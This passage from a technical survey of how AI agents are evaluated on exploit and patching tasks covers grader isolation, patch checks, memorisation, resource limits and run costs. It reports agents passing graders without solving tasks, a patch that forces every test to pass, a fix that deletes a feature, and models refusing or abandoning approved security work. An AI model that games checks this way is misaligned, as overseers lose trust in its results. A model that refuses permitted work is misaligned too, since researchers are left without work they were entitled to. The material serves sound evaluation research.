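
The evaluators stop the agent's container, collect the source files that the agent changed, put them into a fresh copy of the original environment, and add their own tests. A fake download tool stays behind in the old container. *sudo L7* also ignores the repository's git settings when collecting the changes, because an agent could use those settings to hide an edit.

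The patch itself can still interfere with the tests. On SWE-bench, an earlier coding benchmark, a patch can add a file that the test program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. To prevent this, SplitBench runs the tests in the clean container and sends the program's outputs to a separate grader. The grader compares them with the expected answers, which never enter the container. Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 attacks on tasks they had converted to this design. The benchmarks' original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. On a security task, one of the original graders passed an attack that only deleted the vulnerable file.

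This protection still depends on good tests. In a separate trial, attacking agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. Of their 168 completed attempts, 42 got past SplitBench without solving the task. In 33 of those 42, the benchmark's own tests were too weak.

The weakest common test of a vulnerability patch is to run the original PoC and see whether the program still crashes. PatchBench uses stricter checks.

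- **Crashing inputs:** the patched program must handle the original PoC and other inputs that trigger the same bug without a sanitizer error.
- **Harmless inputs:** it must not produce new errors, and its output must match that of a reference version with a correct fix.
- **Unit tests:** it must pass all of the project's own tests that the reference version passes.

Testing with harmless inputs catches patches that stop a crash by removing a feature. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, an agent called Buttercup avoided a memory error by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. The PoC no longer crashed the program, but the program could no longer extract that information.

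Shen and colleagues found that, across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed all the checks. Using the PoC alone inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. It also misranked some agents. With OpenHands, an open-source agent program, GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the crashes and Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped 77.9%, but Gemini solved slightly more tasks, 44.1% against 42.3%.

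To produce the additional inputs, Shen and colleagues run two ten-minute fuzzing stages for each task. The first starts from the PoC and explores nearby paths through the program, and the second searches more widely. The first stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, and the second found 4. Fuzzing all 213 tasks one at a time would take 71 hours. Evaluators only need to do this once, because they can use the same inputs for every agent, but they still have to compile each new patch and test it on those inputs.

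In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the checks still left part of the underlying bug unfixed. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's solve rate from 59.2% to about 55%. The method also needs a correct fix for comparison, which a benchmark can provide but a developer facing a new bug doesn't have.

### What the model remembers

A sandbox can't remove what a model learned in training. The finding by Shen and colleagues that about 25% of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own rests on a similarity score from 0 to 1:

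score = 0.3 × matching code + 0.3 × matching code with extra weight on keywords + 0.2 × matching structure + 0.2 × matching data flow

The code terms compare the changed lines and keep additions separate from deletions. The other terms compare the surrounding code, including how values move between variables. The score ignores comments and treats different literal values, such as the text of two error messages, as equivalent. The researchers counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75. In a check on 100 other patches, human reviewers also considered every patch above this threshold substantially similar.

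The share was only 11% when the same models saw just the vulnerable code and could not explore the repository or run anything. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context an agent gets helps the model recall the fix. But the 25% may not all come from memory. An agent that can test its work may also reach the developers' solution through ordinary debugging. The researchers describe a ban on web tools only for PatchBench, so agents in the other tests may also have looked up the fix.

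Evaluators can make it harder for a model to rely on fixes it saw in training by changing the task, as PatchBench does when it moves old bugs into newer, rewritten code. They can also choose bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data ends, though newer models may soon have those fixes in their training data. NIST suggests sharing solutions only on request, so that they are less likely to enter training data. PatchBench is public, so future models may learn its answers, but researchers can use the same method to make new tasks.

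## How much memory, processor time and disk does a run need, and what do the limits do to scores?

Limits on memory, processor time and disk protect the other runs on a machine, but setting them too low can make a capable agent fail.

### How Linux limits memory and processor time

Docker and Kubernetes put a container's processes in a control group. The kernel tracks the group's total resource use and enforces limits on it. Limiting disk space requires a separate mechanism.

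| Resource | What the limit covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The memory that all the processes use together | The kernel reclaims what it can, then kills a process |
| Processor | Processor time in each short period | The processes pause until the next period |
| Processes | The number of processes and threads | New ones fail to start |
| Disk | The size of a file system or virtual disk | Writes fail |

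*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft and a hard memory limit in Linux. When a group of processes exceeds the soft limit, the kernel slows them and tries to reclaim memory, for example by discarding cached copies of files. If the group reaches the hard limit and the kernel can't reclaim enough, an out-of-memory kill ends one of the processes, usually the one using the most memory.

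When a container runs out of memory, the damage depends on which process the kernel kills. If it kills a compiler, the build fails and the agent can try again with fewer parallel jobs. If it kills the agent's own program, which often runs in the same container, the run ends and the model loses its progress. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues give each command its own control group inside the container's group, so a limit on a test program doesn't have to affect the agent. A harness that runs outside the sandbox, as in Inspect, also keeps running when a process inside is killed.

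A process that reaches its hard memory limit isn't always killed. *SkillEffect* (2026), a paper on agent tools that work within a fixed amount of memory, reports cases where the kernel reclaimed enough memory for the tool to finish, and doesn't count them as failures. The kernel counts kills separately from limit hits, so evaluators can check after each run whether a kill occurred.

A processor limit caps how much processor time a container can use in a given period. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage a changing stream of work, each container may use 400,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000-microsecond period, which equals four processors working continuously. A container that reaches the limit keeps running but takes longer to finish its work, which can matter if the run has a time limit.

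Too little processor time can also cause failures that look like bugs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes a coding task whose tests deadlocked in the developers' sandbox because some threads didn't get enough time on the processor. The developers fixed this by changing the tests so that their threads yielded the processor to one another.

The process limit stops a program that keeps starting copies of itself. *SkillEffect* allows 256 processes in each container. Threads also count towards the limit, so a large parallel build can reach it even when nothing is wrong. The build then stops with an error unrelated to the code the agent changed.

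Evaluators can reserve a guaranteed amount of each resource for a container and set a hard ceiling on how much it may use. Kubernetes has settings for both. Docker's usual memory option sets only the ceiling, so a run is sure of getting its full amount of memory only if the ceilings of all the containers together fit within the host's memory.

Some systems record a limit without enforcing it. *AOS-Bench* lists 8 GiB (about 8.6 GB) of memory per container, but measured use could exceed that. The prompt also tells the agent that it has four cores and 8 GB. The paper warns that anyone who changes the limits must change the prompt too, or the agent will plan for the wrong amount.

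### Why disk is harder to limit

A container starts from a read-only image and stores its changes in a writable layer on the host's disk. This layer often has no size limit by default, so one run can fill the disk and make every other run on the machine fail.

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents write inputs that crash vulnerable programs. In a preliminary run, their smallest model got stuck in a loop and filled the writable disk. They then made the container's main file system read-only and limited its two temporary areas to 8 GB and 2 GB. The agent could still write to its task directory, so evaluators who copy this design should limit the size of that directory as well.

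The temporary areas use tmpfs, a file system that keeps files in memory, and these files normally count towards the container's memory limit. An agent with 8 GB of memory would therefore run out if it wrote 8 GB of test inputs to such an area, even though the area had not exceeded its own limit.

Docker can limit the size of the writable layer directly, depending on the storage driver, the component that combines the image with the container's changes. With the widely used overlay2 driver, the limit works only if the host's disk uses the XFS file system with project quotas switched on. Many Linux machines use ext4 instead, where Docker can't apply this limit. The drivers for the Btrfs and ZFS file systems have their own quotas. Evaluators can check that the limit works on any setup by trying to write a file larger than it allows.

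A virtual machine avoids this dependence because its virtual disk has a fixed size. However, the file behind a virtual disk often grows only as the guest writes to it. Evaluators can therefore create more virtual disks than the host has room for and discover the problem only when several runs fill their disks at once.

### What uses the resources in security work

A sanitizer build needs more memory than an ordinary one. A program built with AddressSanitizer, which detects many of the memory errors in these tasks, can need several times its usual memory because the sanitizer records which parts of memory are valid, leaves gaps around objects and delays the reuse of freed memory. It also reserves a huge range of memory addresses, most of which it never uses. A control group counts only the memory in use, but a limit on reserved addresses would stop the program from starting.

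Compiling in parallel can suddenly exhaust a container's memory. Build tools often start one job per processor, and in a container many count the host's processors instead of the container's share. On the 96-processor machines used for ExploitGym, such a build could start 96 compilers in a container with 8 GB of memory, leaving about 85 MB for each, when compiling a single C++ file can take hundreds of megabytes. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a fixed number of jobs in the build script.

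A fuzzer uses all the processor time it can get and saves the inputs that reach new parts of the program. These files are usually small, but there can be so many that the file system reaches its maximum number of files before it runs out of space.

Crashes can use a lot of disk if Linux saves a core dump, a copy of the program's memory at the moment it crashed. Twenty core dumps of 2 GB each would take 40 GB. The kernel setting for where core dumps go applies to the whole machine, so they may be saved outside the container, where its disk limit doesn't apply. Evaluators can limit the size of core dumps or turn them off, although an agent might use one to study a crash.

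Browser and kernel tasks also come with large source trees, and building them creates many more files. An agent that compiles the same source with and without a sanitizer, or with different defences, may keep several complete builds on disk.

Zheng and colleagues tracked memory use during 144 runs of ordinary coding tasks, using Claude Code with two models and no resource limits. The agent program itself used about 185 MB. Tests and package installations typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the highest peaks reached about 4 GB.

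Most bursts lasted one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. A limit near the average would have killed this run, while reserving enough memory for the peak would have left most of it idle. Memory use also built up by as much as 502 MB when agents repeated a test, so a limit high enough for the first attempt could be too low for a later one.

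Peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks, which is a good reason to set limits for each task instead of for a whole benchmark. These were not security tasks, and sanitizers and C++ builds may push the peaks higher, so evaluators should measure peak memory on their own tasks.

### What limits do published evaluations use?

Wang and colleagues give ExploitGym quotas of 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory but describe no disk limit. The target also needs resources. In MobileCybench, for example, each run starts a simulated phone with 2,048 MB of memory, and most applications also need a server.

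General coding evaluations use a wide range of limits. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, allows more memory for a multilingual benchmark than for SWE-bench Verified because compiled languages need more. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of varied agent tasks, sets limits for each task and gives every container 10 GB of disk. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make graders harder to cheat, uses much smaller containers.

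| Tasks | Memory per container |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench and SETA, in Zeng and colleagues | 2 GiB |
| SWE-bench Verified, in *Step 3.5 Flash* | 4 GB |
| ExploitGym | 8 GB |
| SkillsBench | 2 to 10 GB, depending on the task |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, in *Step 3.5 Flash* | 12 GB |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, in *Step 3.5 Flash* | 16 GB |

The first and last rows involve the same family of command-line tasks, but one container has about eight times as much memory as the other, which matters when comparing scores from the two studies.

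In García-Carrasco and colleagues' CyberGym setup, the agent's container needs fewer resources because it contains no compiler and a separate server runs each input on the vulnerable and patched programs. The language models needed the most hardware. The researchers ran them locally on a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, of which the largest model configuration reserved about 85 GB.

Container images take up disk space before a run starts. In the coding benchmark that Zheng and colleagues used, the images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB, with a median of about 3.5 GB, and 114 images took up 456 GB in total. Containers running the same task can share one copy of its image, so repeating a task takes much less space than running many different tasks at once.

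### How much can the limits change a score?

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a February experiment on this question. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a Kubernetes cluster, and its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container this amount and allowed it no more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The official leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

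Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No statistically significant difference (p = 0.40) |
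| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. If the limits had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time (p < 0.001).

Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly absorbed short spikes in use, so fewer containers crashed. The success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that would otherwise have run out of memory were already heading towards a wrong solution and failed anyway.

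Above that level, the tasks became easier. Infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The agents could use approaches that had exceeded the lower limits, such as installing large packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory.

A tight memory limit can favour some models over others whose approach is also reasonable. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing several large Python packages, and the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

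Three times the recommended amount may still affect scores. Scores across the moderate settings differed by just under 2 points, which could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is large enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with other Claude models and found the same effect, although its size varied. It had not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran 227 SWE-bench coding problems ten times each, with up to five times the baseline memory. The score rose by only 1.54 points, probably because these problems use fewer resources.

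*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found a larger gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where removing the limits on memory and on the agent's time raised success rates by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that kept running out of time, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of memory limits than Anthropic's.

The same paper found that running several tasks at once could affect scores even when each container stayed within its limits. The runs shared the machine's network connection, which slowed package downloads and left less time for the tasks. Installing packages in the image beforehand avoids most of this delay.

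### Would security tasks show the same pattern?

Anthropic tested general command-line tasks and ordinary coding, so its percentages may not apply to exploit or patching tasks. Resource limits could affect scores more when agents build big C or C++ programs. Building a C compiler, which resembles the first stage of many security tasks, was one of the Terminal-Bench tasks whose scores improved most with more memory.

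Extra memory helps a build only until the build fits in memory, but a fuzzer with twice as many processors can try roughly twice as many inputs in the same time. Scores on tasks that involve fuzzing might therefore keep rising as the processor limit increases. More memory would probably make little difference in tasks where the agent mostly reads code and writes a single input, as in the CyberGym setup without a compiler.

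Evaluators can repeat Anthropic's test on a sample of their own tasks, keeping the model and harness the same and raising the limits in steps. They should record the score and the number of out-of-memory kills at each step. Anthropic advises setting a guaranteed allocation and a ceiling far enough apart to prevent false failures, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. A ceiling of three times the recommended amount met these criteria for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks may need a different multiple.

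Evaluators can estimate the minimum memory for a patching task by applying the developers' fix, building the program, running the tests and measuring peak memory use. The agent will need more because it also runs debuggers, keeps old builds and tries things that fail. Exploit tasks often have no known solution to measure, so evaluators have to measure the build, the proof-of-concept input and a few trial runs instead.

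The right limits also depend on the purpose of the study. Moderate limits are enough for comparing two models, as long as both get the same ones. A researcher measuring how dangerous a model could be should allow more, because a real attacker can rent a larger machine, and a tight limit could make the model look safer than it is.

Evaluators should also decide beforehand how to score a run that the kernel kills for running out of memory. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks out of 100 and the kernel kills 6 of the unsuccessful runs. Leaving those 6 out would raise the score from 50% to about 53%. Anthropic's results suggest that most such runs would have failed anyway, so 53% would be too high.

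If a run hits its limit, it is better to repeat it with a higher one, provided the evaluators apply the same rule to every model. A run killed because the whole host was short of memory should always be repeated, since another run may have caused the shortage.

### How many runs fit on one machine?

The number of runs that fit depends on whichever resource runs out first. For each resource, the evaluators divide what the host has by what one run needs and round down. The smallest result is the host's capacity:

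runs = the smallest of (host processors ÷ processors per run), (host memory ÷ memory per run) and (host disk ÷ disk per run)

Zeng and colleagues use hosts with 64 virtual processors and 256 GiB of memory, and give each terminal task 1 processor and 2 GiB. The table compares this with an illustrative security task that needs 4 processors, 16 GiB of memory and 40 GB of disk. The 500 GB of free disk is also illustrative.

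| Resource | Host | Terminal task | Runs that fit | Security task (illustrative) | Runs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 64 | 1 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Memory | 256 GiB | 2 GiB | 128 | 16 GiB | 16 |
| Disk | 500 GB free (illustrative) | Not included | | 40 GB | 12 |

The host has enough processors to run 64 terminal tasks at once, which would use only half its memory. It has enough disk to run the security task 12 times at once. With at least 640 GB of free disk, it could run 16, the most that either its processors or its memory would allow.

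Fewer will fit in practice. If the evaluators keep 4 processors and 16 GiB for the host itself, 15 security tasks fit, assuming there is enough disk. If each run also has a target that needs 1 processor and 2 GiB, the number falls to 12, again limited by processors. Container images, logs and grading containers also take up space.

The same calculation works for the machines that Wang and colleagues used for ExploitGym. The 96-processor type has 384 GB of memory, enough for 48 agents, but only enough processors for 24. A larger type, with 288 virtual processors and 1,080 GB, has enough memory for 135 agents but only enough processors for 72. Processors run out first on both types, even before counting the targets.

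Zheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that memory runs out first. The difference comes from how the processors are shared. Their agents spent much of their time waiting for the model and used less than 14% of one processor on average, so memory becomes the limit when many runs share the processors. The researchers estimated that a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory would fit 32 to 64 runs if each had enough memory for its peak use.

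Sharing processors between runs saves money, but each run's speed then depends on how heavily the others use them. Evaluators should therefore reserve processors for exploits that depend on precise timing.

Allocating more memory than the host has is riskier. *TenonAgent* (2026), a paper on running agents when memory is scarce, tested this with Firecracker microVMs. With a basic scheduler, out-of-memory failures reduced the success rate to between 20% and 70%. With the paper's own scheduler, which adjusts how many agents may run as memory fills up, every attempt succeeded. Every attempt also succeeded with a fixed cap on the number of agents, if the cap was low enough. For a study, a low cap is simpler and makes the conditions easier to describe.

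Giving each task a memory guarantee and a higher ceiling lets tasks share spare memory without much risk. The 64 terminal tasks are guaranteed 128 GiB in total, which leaves another 128 GiB free. If each task has a ceiling of 6 GiB, three times its guarantee, half of them could reach their ceilings at once before the host ran out. Most bursts in Zheng and colleagues' data lasted only a second or two, so the host should rarely run out unless the runs all start with the same large build. Starting them a few minutes apart would reduce that risk.

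### What should a paper disclose?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the MobileCybench harness doesn't fix the processors, memory or disk that each run gets from its host, and the paper doesn't report them. The logs also omit the host's kernel version for some runs. Seven of the 500 runs ended in recorded infrastructure errors, which is too few to change the overall results much. However, a slow machine would give the agent less time to work without necessarily producing an error.

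Runs with the same processor quota can still differ, because four processors on one machine may not do the same amount of work as four on another. Wang and colleagues used three types of machine for ExploitGym, including one with 192 physical cores that appear to software as 384. They don't say which models ran on which machines, so a reader can't check whether every model had equally fast hardware.

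A paper should give enough detail for someone else to recreate the conditions and spot unfair differences between models:

- The processor limit for the agent and the target, and the type of processor.
- The guaranteed memory and the ceiling, and whether the system enforced the ceiling. The paper should also say whether containers could use swap, which is disk space that stands in for memory.
- The limit on processes and threads.
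- The disk space for each run and how the evaluators limited it, including any temporary file systems held in memory.
- The number of runs on each machine at once, and whether their ceilings added up to more than the machine had.
- The number of out-of-memory kills and other infrastructure errors for each model, and how the evaluators scored them.
- What the prompt told the agent about its resources.

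A paper that tests teams of agents should also say whether the team shares one set of limits. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), two agents work on a Terminal-Bench task in the same container, with the same total limits as a single agent. The comparison between one agent and two therefore also reflects a difference in resources per agent.

Where these details are missing, Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads smaller than 3 percentage points. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% with the same limits. This lead of about 4 points is above the threshold, but the threshold comes from Terminal-Bench and could be too low for tasks that involve heavy builds or fuzzing.

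## What does one run cost, and what do caps on time and money change?

Calls to the language model usually make up most of a run's cost. Providers charge by the token, which is often a short word or part of one. They price input (everything the model receives) and output (everything it writes, including its reasoning) separately. They charge less for cached input, which is input they have processed recently.

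The other costs are the machines, the storage, the grading and people's time:

run cost = (fresh input tokens × price) + (cached input tokens × price) + (output tokens × price) + host time + storage + grading + human review

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt. In each request, the model writes 400 tokens and the command it runs returns 600, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens. After the first request, the agent makes 200 more.

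The model has no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole history every time. The first request contains 10,000 tokens and the last contains 210,000. Over the run, the provider receives 22.11 million input tokens, of which only 210,000 are new. The prices below are illustrative. They set cached input at a tenth of the price of fresh input, a common discount.

| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
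|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 210,000 tokens | $5 per million | $1.05 |
| Cached input | 21.9 million tokens | $0.50 per million | $10.95 |
| Output | 80,400 tokens | $25 per million | $2.01 |
| Host for the agent and target | 1.5 hours | $0.40 per hour | $0.60 |
| Storage for logs and files | 2 GB for a year | $0.02 per GB per month | $0.48 |
| Grading by a second model | One short run | | $1.00 |
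| Human review | 5 minutes | $60 per hour | $5.00 |
| Total | | | $21.09 |

The model calls cost $14.01. Without caching, the same calls would cost $112.56, about eight times as much, because all 22.11 million input tokens would be charged at the full price. Even with caching, rereading the history costs more than the model's output.

Long runs are therefore disproportionately expensive. If this agent made 400 further requests instead of 200, and nothing shortened its history, its total input would nearly quadruple. Many agent programs prevent this by replacing old parts of the history with a summary, but the model may then have to reread files whose details the summary left out.

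The caching discount usually applies only while the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. If a harness puts the current time or the remaining budget at the top, the provider has to process the whole prompt again on every request. Deleting the oldest messages has a similar effect. Caches also expire, often after a few minutes without use, so an agent's cache can expire while it compiles a large program. Near the end of the example run, a history of 200,000 tokens costs $0.10 to reread from the cache and $1.00 after the cache has expired.

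In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 286 model calls and $21.76 per task. That is about 7.6 cents per call, close to the 7 cents in the example.

### What have published runs cost?

Cost figures are available for exploit and patching tasks, and for the related task of finding a vulnerability. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied vulnerability finding on CyberGym. Their agents received a program's source code and the entry point for test inputs, but no description of the bug, and had to write an input that crashed the program.

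| Task | Agent program and model | Average cost per run | Cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, ExploitGym | Codex, GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 2 hours |
| | Codex, GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 2 hours |
| | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 2 hours |
| | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | 2 hours |
| | Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 2 hours |
| | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 2 hours |
| Patch, PatchBench | 11 agents together | About $2.77 | $5 for most agents |
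| Find a crash, CyberGym, 10 tasks | Codex, GPT-5.5 | $2.14 | 2 hours |
| | OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.86 | 2 hours |
| Find a crash, CyberGym, 20 other tasks | Codex, GPT-5.5 | $6.63 | 2 hours |
| | OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.22 | 2 hours |

All these figures date from 2026. The PatchBench average is the total of about $6,500 that Shen and colleagues report, divided by 11 agents and 213 tasks. The CyberGym averages are also calculated from totals. Wang and colleagues give no cost for Claude Mythos Preview, so the table omits that model, which solved the most ExploitGym tasks.

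The three average costs per run for Codex with GPT-5.5 are $2.14, $6.63 and $34.55. The first two come from the same benchmark and study, so a different selection of tasks can triple the average. The $34.55 figure, from ExploitGym, is probably higher because turning a crash into a working attack takes extra work, though the settings may also have differed. Evaluators should therefore run a few of their own tasks before relying on someone else's average.

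The agent program can matter as much as the model. Lu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three programs on the first ten CyberGym tasks. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, found a crash in all ten tasks for $8.58 in total. EnIGMA, which has special commands for debugging and decompiling programs, found crashes in five for $21.06. The agent program from the Cybench benchmark also found crashes in five, for $49.34, nearly six times OpenCode's cost. The two more expensive programs cut off old history, which the researchers suggest may discard useful context and benefit less from caching. But the programs also differ in other ways, and the data can't isolate the effect of cutting history.

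### What do these figures leave out?

Most published costs cover only model calls. Shen and colleagues describe their $6,500 as inference cost, which leaves out the machines that ran the containers, the fuzzing that produced extra test inputs and the time people spent correcting reference patches. Wang and colleagues call their costs estimates and give no separate figures for host machines or the agents that judged the exploits. Lu and colleagues include the extra models that some cost-saving methods use, but not the server that checked whether each input crashed the program.

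Leaving host time out of a cost table matters more as models get cheaper. At the illustrative $0.40 an hour, the host would add only about $0.47 to the $34.55 bill for an average 70-minute GPT-5.5 run on ExploitGym. The cheapest CyberGym runs, by OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 21 minutes, so host time at the same price would cost $0.14 per run, nearly two-thirds as much as the model calls.

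MobileCybench includes token counts and dollar costs for each run, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have audited the total computing used on the host. When they replayed a saved exploit to grade it again, the new timings could overwrite the originals. The model costs also exclude the researchers' work. Writing and reviewing the checks that decide whether an attack succeeded took about 30 hours for each application, even with help from AI coding tools. For 13 applications and 500 runs, that comes to about 47 minutes of human work per run, or $47 at an illustrative $60 an hour. The human cost per run falls with each additional run, because the same checks work for new agents.

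Human review can become more expensive as agents improve, because someone may have to read every successful exploit to see which bug it used. With automated judges, people read only the disputed cases, but evaluators should include the judges' model calls in the cost of a run.

### Why can a low average mislead?

Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average cost on ExploitGym, partly because it often stopped early. Wang and colleagues read the records of its runs and found that it frequently concluded that the vulnerability was impossible to exploit. Its average run took 14 minutes and 54 model calls, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for the older Opus 4.6. They also ran Opus 4.7 at a lower effort setting than Opus 4.6, which may have reduced its cost further.

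Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than half as many as Opus 4.6, so it seems to have given up on some that it could have solved. Giving up can still be the right decision, since some ExploitGym bugs may be unexploitable.

Dividing what a model spent on the whole benchmark by the number of tasks it solved gives a different ranking:

| Model | Successes in 898 tasks | Average successful run | Average of all runs | Total spending per success |
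|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | About $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | About $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | About $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | About $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | About $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | About $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most per run but the least per success. Cost per success is a rough figure for the models with few successes, because one or two more would change it considerably. GPT-5.5 also solved harder tasks, including 22 kernel exploits, so its successes aren't equivalent to the other models'.

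The average cost of a successful run is also a poor basis for a budget. For five of the six models, successful runs cost less than the average run, because an agent that finds an exploit can stop, while one that fails may continue until time runs out. Opus 4.7's successful runs instead cost more than twice its average, which fits the finding that it often abandoned tasks early.

Refusals can also lower the average cost. In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to continue in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, although Anthropic had approved the researchers' access for security work. The refusal was the last turn in 51 of the 66 affected runs. A run that ends this way costs less than a full attempt but is weak evidence of the model's skill. Evaluators should report the number of refusals and early exits alongside the average cost.

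### Where do the tokens go?

Lu and colleagues ran four agents on ten CyberGym tasks, first without any cost-saving method and then with each of four, for a total of 200 runs. The runs used 776.6 million tokens in 32,924 requests, or about 3.9 million tokens per run and 23,600 per request.

Requests to find and understand code used 43.1% of the tokens, and requests to reason about the vulnerability and how to trigger it used another 17.3%. Together they used from 44% of the tokens in Codex to 71% in EnIGMA. These shares include the history sent with each request, so work done late in a run counts for more tokens than the same work done earlier.

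The split between the two stages is also less certain than their combined 60% share. A script first assigned only 4.8% of the tokens to reasoning about the vulnerability. A model then reviewed the labels and found that the script had often labeled reading code to test a particular theory as general code reading. Correcting this moved about 12 percentage points to reasoning about the vulnerability and barely changed the combined share. In a later check, the final labels matched human reviewers' judgment on 188 of 200 requests.

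Agents failed to produce a crash in 67 runs. One researcher identified what had blocked the agent in each one and, when there were several causes, split the run equally among them.

| What blocked the agent | Share of failures | Share of all tokens used on this work |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the vulnerability and its trigger | 40.3% | 17.3% |
| Finding and understanding code | 28.4% | 43.1% |
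| Environment and software support | 16.4% | |
| Everything else, including tool calls and writing the input | 14.9% | |

Agents used more tokens on reading code than on anything else, but they more often failed because they couldn't work out what conditions would trigger the bug. Reading code with fewer tokens would therefore lower the cost of a run but might not help the agent solve more tasks. Roughly one failure in six came from the environment's setup. Only one person assigned the causes of failure, so those percentages are less certain than the token counts.

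Of the 67 failed runs, 38 showed no sign that the agent had ever tested an input and seen the result. Of those 38, 17 came from the Cybench program, 17 from EnIGMA and 4 from Codex. An agent that never tests anything may be stuck on an earlier step, so forcing it to test sooner might not help. Even so, when a run has spent several dollars without testing an input, its logs are worth checking early.

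### Which savings worked?

A cost-saving method is useful only if the agent still succeeds. Lu and colleagues paired each of 160 runs that used one of the four methods with a run by the same agent on the same task without it. Both runs succeeded and the method lowered the cost in only 39 pairs (24.4%). Only the run with the method succeeded in 14 pairs, and only the run without it succeeded in 21.

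One reason is that the methods themselves cost money. Revelio, which gives the agent a ranked list of possible vulnerabilities, reduced Codex's model cost to about 61% of the original, but preparing the list raised the total to 115%. The information was also often unsuitable, for example because it concerned a different bug or left out a condition the agent needed.

The researchers later tested the same methods on 20 other tasks, together with a new one of their own called AVRI. The results for Codex with GPT-5.5 were quite different:

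| Method | What it gives the agent | Change in total cost, first 10 tasks | Change in total cost, 20 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiet | A shortened history | −26% | +33% |
| Revelio | A ranked list of possible vulnerabilities | +15% | −2% |
| PAgent | Feedback on which code an input reached | −21% | +41% |
| CodeGraph | A searchable map of how functions call each other | −27% | +26% |
| AVRI | Saved links between the input and unsafe operations | Not tested | −18% |

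For Codex, every method tested on both sets had the opposite effect on cost the second time. The three that had saved money on the first set raised the cost on the second, while Revelio, which had clearly raised the cost on the first, saved a tiny amount on the second. With only one run per task, a few unusually long runs can determine the total. OpenCode's results were more consistent. All four methods raised its cost on both sets, although it used a different DeepSeek model on the second.

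AVRI keeps a record of what the agent has learned about the code. In an example from the paper, a program copies part of its input into an eight-byte buffer, but only if the input passes a check in another function. To cause a crash, the agent has to combine the buffer's size with the conditions in that check. With ordinary tools, it reads both functions and may have to read them again after its history has been shortened. AVRI stores the combined conditions and their locations in the source, so the agent can retrieve them later.

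On the 20 tasks, AVRI lowered the cost by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode, and neither agent found fewer crashes. The saving is plausible because AVRI targets the most expensive part of the work. But the researchers tested their own method on a single set of tasks, with one selected run each. In the same kind of test, PAgent cut Codex's cost by 21%, but it raised the cost on a second set of tasks. AVRI needs to be tested in repeated runs on new tasks before evaluators can count on the saving.

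Evaluators can lower costs more safely by keeping the cache discount, installing tools in advance and fixing environment problems before the first run, because none of these changes what the agent has to work out for itself.

### When does a cap change the result?

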